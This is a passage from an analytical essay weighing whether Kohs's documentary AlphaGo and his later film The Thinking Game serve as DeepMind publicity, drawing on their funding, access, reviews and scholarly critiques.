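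The bluntest accusation is against Kohs's other film about DeepMind, *The Thinking Game*, a 2024 portrait of Hassabis. Next Best Picture gave it 2 out of 10 and wrote that such films "play like advertisements, PR-influenced portfolios for their subjects". The review mentions Kohs's documentaries about sled-dog racing and a Neil Diamond tribute act, but not *AlphaGo*. Reviewers of *AlphaGo* were milder. Science & Film's reviewer thought Kohs seemed to accept the idea that machines improve people, and wanted more about ethics, but these complaints concern the film's outlook, not its independence. Still, Kohs and the producer Gary Krieg made both films inside the same company, so the accusation is worth testing on *AlphaGo* too.

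### Who started it, and who paid

The fullest account of how the film began comes from Krieg, whom Eric McClanahan interviewed together with Kohs in February 2025 for Ain't It Cool News' *THE THINKING GAME Streams this Friday*. In early 2016 Krieg was at Google Creative Lab, an in-house studio that makes advertising and other creative work for Google. Hassabis contacted the Lab to ask if it could send a camera crew to document the match in Seoul. Krieg and Kohs knew each other from making commercials, some of them for Nike, and Kohs had also worked for the Lab, which therefore considered him "a trusted filmmaker". The crew went to London first, to film the last weeks before the engineers stopped changing the program's code. By the second day in Seoul, Krieg said, they knew they had a feature film. (Kohs had told the audience at Tribeca that he knew it after game four.)

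DeepMind asked for the original footage, and a part of Google supplied the crew. That makes the footage a commission in the ordinary sense, and Google very probably paid for at least the first weeks of filming. The finished film is less clearly a commission. It premiered thirteen months after the match, and Krieg did not say who paid for the editing, the music and the rest of the production, or whether he was still at Google by then.

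The credits don't settle it either. Moxie Pictures' page for the film names Moxie as the production company and Dan Levinson and Robert Fernandez as executive producers. Hollander's listing for Tribeca names only Fernandez as executive producer. Neither credits Google or DeepMind, although some websites name Google as a producer. Those websites may be wrong, or may reflect Krieg's job at the time. But a production company's credit shows who organised the work, not who paid for it, and businesses that want films about themselves often hire such companies.

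The film's release gives some further evidence about who owned it. At Tribeca a sales agent was offering the rights, and viewers later paid to rent the film, which suggests that somebody hoped to earn money from it. In 2020 DeepMind put the whole film on its own YouTube channel for free. To do so legally, it had to own the film or have the owner's permission, and an outside investor would have had little reason to give away a film that people were still paying to watch. This makes it somewhat more likely that Google owned the film or had bought the right to release it. That is only an inference, since another owner might have agreed in order to reach a larger audience. The sales agent doesn't settle the question either, because a company that had paid for the film could also have used one.

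Editorial control is a separate question from funding. Neither Kohs nor Krieg told Ain't It Cool News who had final say over the cut of *AlphaGo*. The closest evidence is a remark about *The Thinking Game*. Krieg recalled that Hassabis said early on, "Focus on why we're doing it, not how we're doing it." Krieg liked the advice because it suited a film about people. It was not an order, and most directors of popular science films would have made the same choice, but it shows that the film's main subject suggested its focus and the filmmakers agreed. Kohs also said the team simplified *The Thinking Game* after test audiences found early versions too hard to follow, so DeepMind's wishes were not the only influence on the cut.

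### Access to one side

Kohs depended on DeepMind for access, whoever paid for the film. J.B. Spins noted that he "clearly had unfettered access" to DeepMind's team but did not have the same access to Lee's. Viewers hear the engineers in the control room react to the program's estimates during the games. They see Lee mostly at the board, in public or in interviews, and have to guess from his face what he is thinking. Lee did talk to Kohs, but no camera followed him through his preparation as one followed the engineers through theirs.

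J.B. Spins thought this access also covered the private match with Fan Hui. If Krieg's account is right, the crew could not have filmed that match, because Fan lost in London the previous October and Hassabis asked for a crew only when the Seoul match was coming up. Any footage of the London match must then have come from someone else, probably DeepMind.

Fan's role adds to the imbalance, because he narrates much of the film and was advising DeepMind by the time of the Seoul match. J.B. Spins valued his "insider insights", and they are among the best things in the film, but it has no equally prominent Go expert who was independent of both sides.

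Kohs was used to working this way. He trained at NFL Films, which the National Football League owns, and spent years filming the league on its behalf. He had access there because the filmmakers and their subjects had the same employer. This background helps explain why DeepMind's staff were comfortable with him, and suggests that he would look for drama and character in an organisation before looking for faults.

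Kohs may have had another reason to stay on good terms with DeepMind. He told Ain't It Cool News that after he and Krieg began following AlphaGo, they "took up a mission" to keep filming behind the scenes at the company. They could go anywhere in the laboratory as long as they did not tell one research team about another's confidential work. A hostile first film would probably have ended that arrangement. Kohs did not say when they made the plan, but he said that within the first year of filming he was already thinking of a Nobel Prize, about six years before Hassabis won one in 2024. That suggests the plan dates from about 2018, when *AlphaGo* was already on Netflix, so he may have finished the film before he had another project to protect.

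None of this is evidence that DeepMind interfered. Kohs needed its consent to film the control-room scenes, the part of the film that nobody could have got from the live broadcast. But viewers cannot know what he saw and left out.

### Cooperation, contest and the missing players

The academic version of the charge is about the match more than the film. Paolo Bory (2019), in *Deep new*, compared the 2016 Seoul match with the 1997 match in New York between the chess champion Garry Kasparov and IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, using newspapers, magazines, biographies, the live broadcasts and the main documentaries about the two events. He argues that IBM and the broadcasters presented the 1997 match as a conflict between humanity and an obscure, humanlike machine that owed its strength to hardware. In 2016 DeepMind and the media told a friendlier story, in which people cooperated with a transparent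 program that was essentially software and not humanlike. Bory concludes that AI companies combine games, spectacle and familiar kinds of story to promote what is new about their products. He adds that stories about beauty and trust can influence how readily people accept AI in everyday life.

Several parts of *AlphaGo* fit this description well. Move 37 is its main example of beauty, and the hopeful remarks by Fan and Lee after the match make the program look like a partner. The scene that Lake disliked, in which the team packs a laptop with the program on it into a briefcase, fits even better. It makes AlphaGo look like software that one person can carry, although the program needed far more hardware than a laptop. The scene leaves viewers with the impression that Bory says DeepMind was promoting, though Kohs may have wanted only a good departure scene.

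Xerxes Minocher (2024), in *The technological drama of AI*, doubts that the two matches were so different. Much of the coverage in 2016 was still about man against machine, and AlphaGo still depended heavily on hardware. DeepMind also kept Go players from using the program, which is hard to reconcile with transparency. Minocher finds the sales pitches similar too. IBM had said that Deep Blue's technology would help to develop drugs and identify DNA, and DeepMind later talked about protein folding and drug discovery. Drawing on earlier work about chess computers, Minocher argues that companies need such promises because the public might otherwise ask why anyone would spend so much on a game. Silver made a similar promise in his remarks after the premiere.

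The film supports Minocher on this point. Reviewers compared it to boxing, with an underdog on each side in turn, and Kohs presents a contest for most of the film before turning to cooperation at the end. That order arguably helps DeepMind more than a friendly tone throughout would have, because viewers first feel the threat and then hear Lee, who lost, say that he gained from the contest.

Minocher also discusses who gets to speak. The article draws on DeepMind's publications, the American Go Association's newsletters and 837 posts from r/baduk, an online Go forum, between 2016 and 2020. In January 2016 a *Nature* editorial suggested that a machine like AlphaGo could become an "oracle" whose users would need faith. Players on the forum were calmer. They did not think beating Fan proved mastery, and one asked, "What can AlphaGo do for the game?" The most popular answer was that such a program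 could analyse endgames, create practice problems and show amateurs where they had gone wrong. Others pointed out that even a program stronger than any human would not have solved Go, because nobody could prove that its moves were the best possible. Some players later helped build their own program, Leela Zero, which anyone could use without DeepMind's permission.

According to Minocher, corporate accounts and the scholars who rely on them leave these people out. Minocher was not writing about the film, but the criticism applies to much of it. Its main speakers are champions, engineers, commentators and well-known thinkers, while amateurs appear mostly as part of a crowd. Leela Zero began after the premiere, so Kohs could not have included it, but he could have asked a few club players what they wanted from AlphaGo. They might have talked about it in more practical terms, with less fear or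 wonder. Still, their absence is weak evidence that the film is publicity, since a film built around two opponents has little room for anybody else.

Minocher also mentions a detail that counts in the film's favour. Some scholars have written that Lee went out to smoke after move 37, but Philippe Sormani's close study of the game found that he left before it. Kohs shows the events in the correct order and did not rearrange the most famous moment of the match to make Lee seem to flee from the move.

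### Defeat, unease and Lee

The film includes things that a simple advertisement would leave out, such as the unfixed bug, AlphaGo's loss in game four and the team's unease at winning.

The bug is better evidence of the film's independence than the defeat. Millions of people had watched the defeat live, so no version of the film could have hidden it, and Kohs needed it for the story. It also did DeepMind little harm, since the program had already won the match. The public would not have noticed if the film had left out the bug. A company that insisted on looking competent would probably have asked Kohs to remove that scene, so either DeepMind had no power to have it removed or it saw that a little trouble would make the team more likeable.

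The same doubt applies to the scenes of the engineers' unease. Viewers who see the winners feeling sorry for the loser tend to think better of the winners, as several reviewers did. The scenes can be sincere and still help the company. They did not win over the Go player Fadedsun, who still wanted to root against DeepMind.

The film's portrayal of Lee is the strongest argument against the charge. J.B. Spins called him the film's hero, even though Kohs had better access to DeepMind's side, and the Los Angeles Times named him first among the film's "engaging human subjects". Lee had no connection with DeepMind and every reason to want its program to lose. A film that makes viewers hope the company's product loses is at least unusual publicity, and it can leave them wary of AI, as it left Véliz. DeepMind still gains something from Lee's popularity, since its win is more impressive when the audience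 admires the man it beat.

On balance, the film's content favours DeepMind more in its outlook than in its facts. Kohs shows the company's mistakes, but he shares its view that the match was a great event from which people can learn. He gives much less time to people who might ask whether DeepMind should build such systems, or who will control them.

### How DeepMind uses the film

DeepMind clearly used the film as promotion. It released *AlphaGo* without advertisements, so it was not trying to make money directly. But it gained an audience of tens of millions for an admiring account of its best-known achievement, on a channel that also presents its newer work.

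The Loop's *AlphaGo full documentary movie* (2020) reprinted the description that DeepMind attached to the free release. That description is almost word for word the text on Moxie Pictures' page, and calls the program "an unproven AI challenger" facing "a legendary Go master". The wording is partly fair, since AlphaGo had never played anyone of Lee's strength, but it also presents a laboratory owned by one of the world's richest companies as an underdog. The similarity shows that DeepMind was willing to describe the film as its producers did, but it does not show who wrote the text, because filmmakers and distributors commonly share publicity text.

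Scenes from the film also illustrate other material. On Google Arts & Culture, a Google website, the Barbican's exhibit places a still beside a first-person account of "our five-match tournament". The writer, evidently someone at DeepMind, argues that move 37 was truly creative because it was both original and effective. Here Kohs's images support DeepMind's own case for what its program achieved.

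Such uses are weak evidence of why Kohs made the film, since a company can promote a favourable film it did not pay for. They do affect how people see the film now, because most viewers have found it on DeepMind's own channel, where the company has no obligation to offer a less favourable view alongside it.

### *The Thinking Game*

Kohs's second film, *The Thinking Game*, followed the same route more quickly. It opened at Tribeca in June 2024, went on sale online in February 2025 and reached British cinemas that March. In November Google released it free on the Google DeepMind channel, about 17 months after the premiere, compared with 35 months for *AlphaGo*. Google's announcement used the first film's reputation to advertise the second, promoting it as the work of "the award-winning team behind AlphaGo". *The Thinking Game* had more than 200 million views within about a month, several times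 as many as *AlphaGo* had received in five years. The total doesn't distinguish between views that came from recommendations, press coverage or paid promotion.

Reviewers raised the question of publicity much more often this time. Leslie Felperin of the Guardian found the film competent and fluent but thought it occasionally resembled a "corporate video". The Reviews Hub called it a "self-propelled documentary" about its own subjects and "ultimately a celebratory film", with only muted warnings about the dangers of AI. The blog post *The thinking game and DeepMind story* (2026) described it as "co-produced by the company itself" but still recommended it. The Film Collaborative, a distributor, invites the accusation by calling Hassabis "a visionary scientist on a relentless quest" on its page for *The Thinking Game*.

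The Next Best Picture review is the harshest but not the most reliable. It objects to the idea that "a chatbot" could have done wonders for vaccines, but AlphaFold is not a chatbot. It also calls Hassabis's work a "truly terrible creation", so the low score partly reflects a dislike of AI. More usefully, it points out that the film gives critics of AI only a few brief clips, which Hassabis and his colleagues then answer.

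Other reviewers noticed the same narrowness but objected less. Film Review Daily's *The Thinking Game* says the film raises the alarming question of how people might abuse AI but aims to tell the history of the research rather than hold a debate. On Rotten Tomatoes' page for *The Thinking Game*, Rich Cline gives the film four out of five for explaining the subject in "an unusually accessible way". Cline's praise does not answer Felperin's complaint, because a film can explain its subject well and still be publicity.

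Kohs did not answer the charge of publicity in his interview with Ain't It Cool News either, because McClanahan did not ask about it. Next Best Picture had already reviewed *The Thinking Game* by then. Its reviewer compared Hassabis with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the wartime laboratory that built the atomic bomb, and wished the film had given him an opponent like Lewis Strauss, the official who helped to end Oppenheimer's government career. In *AlphaGo*, Lee spends five games trying to beat DeepMind's program. *The Thinking Game* has no such opponent, which is probably why Kohs's methods look more like advertising there.
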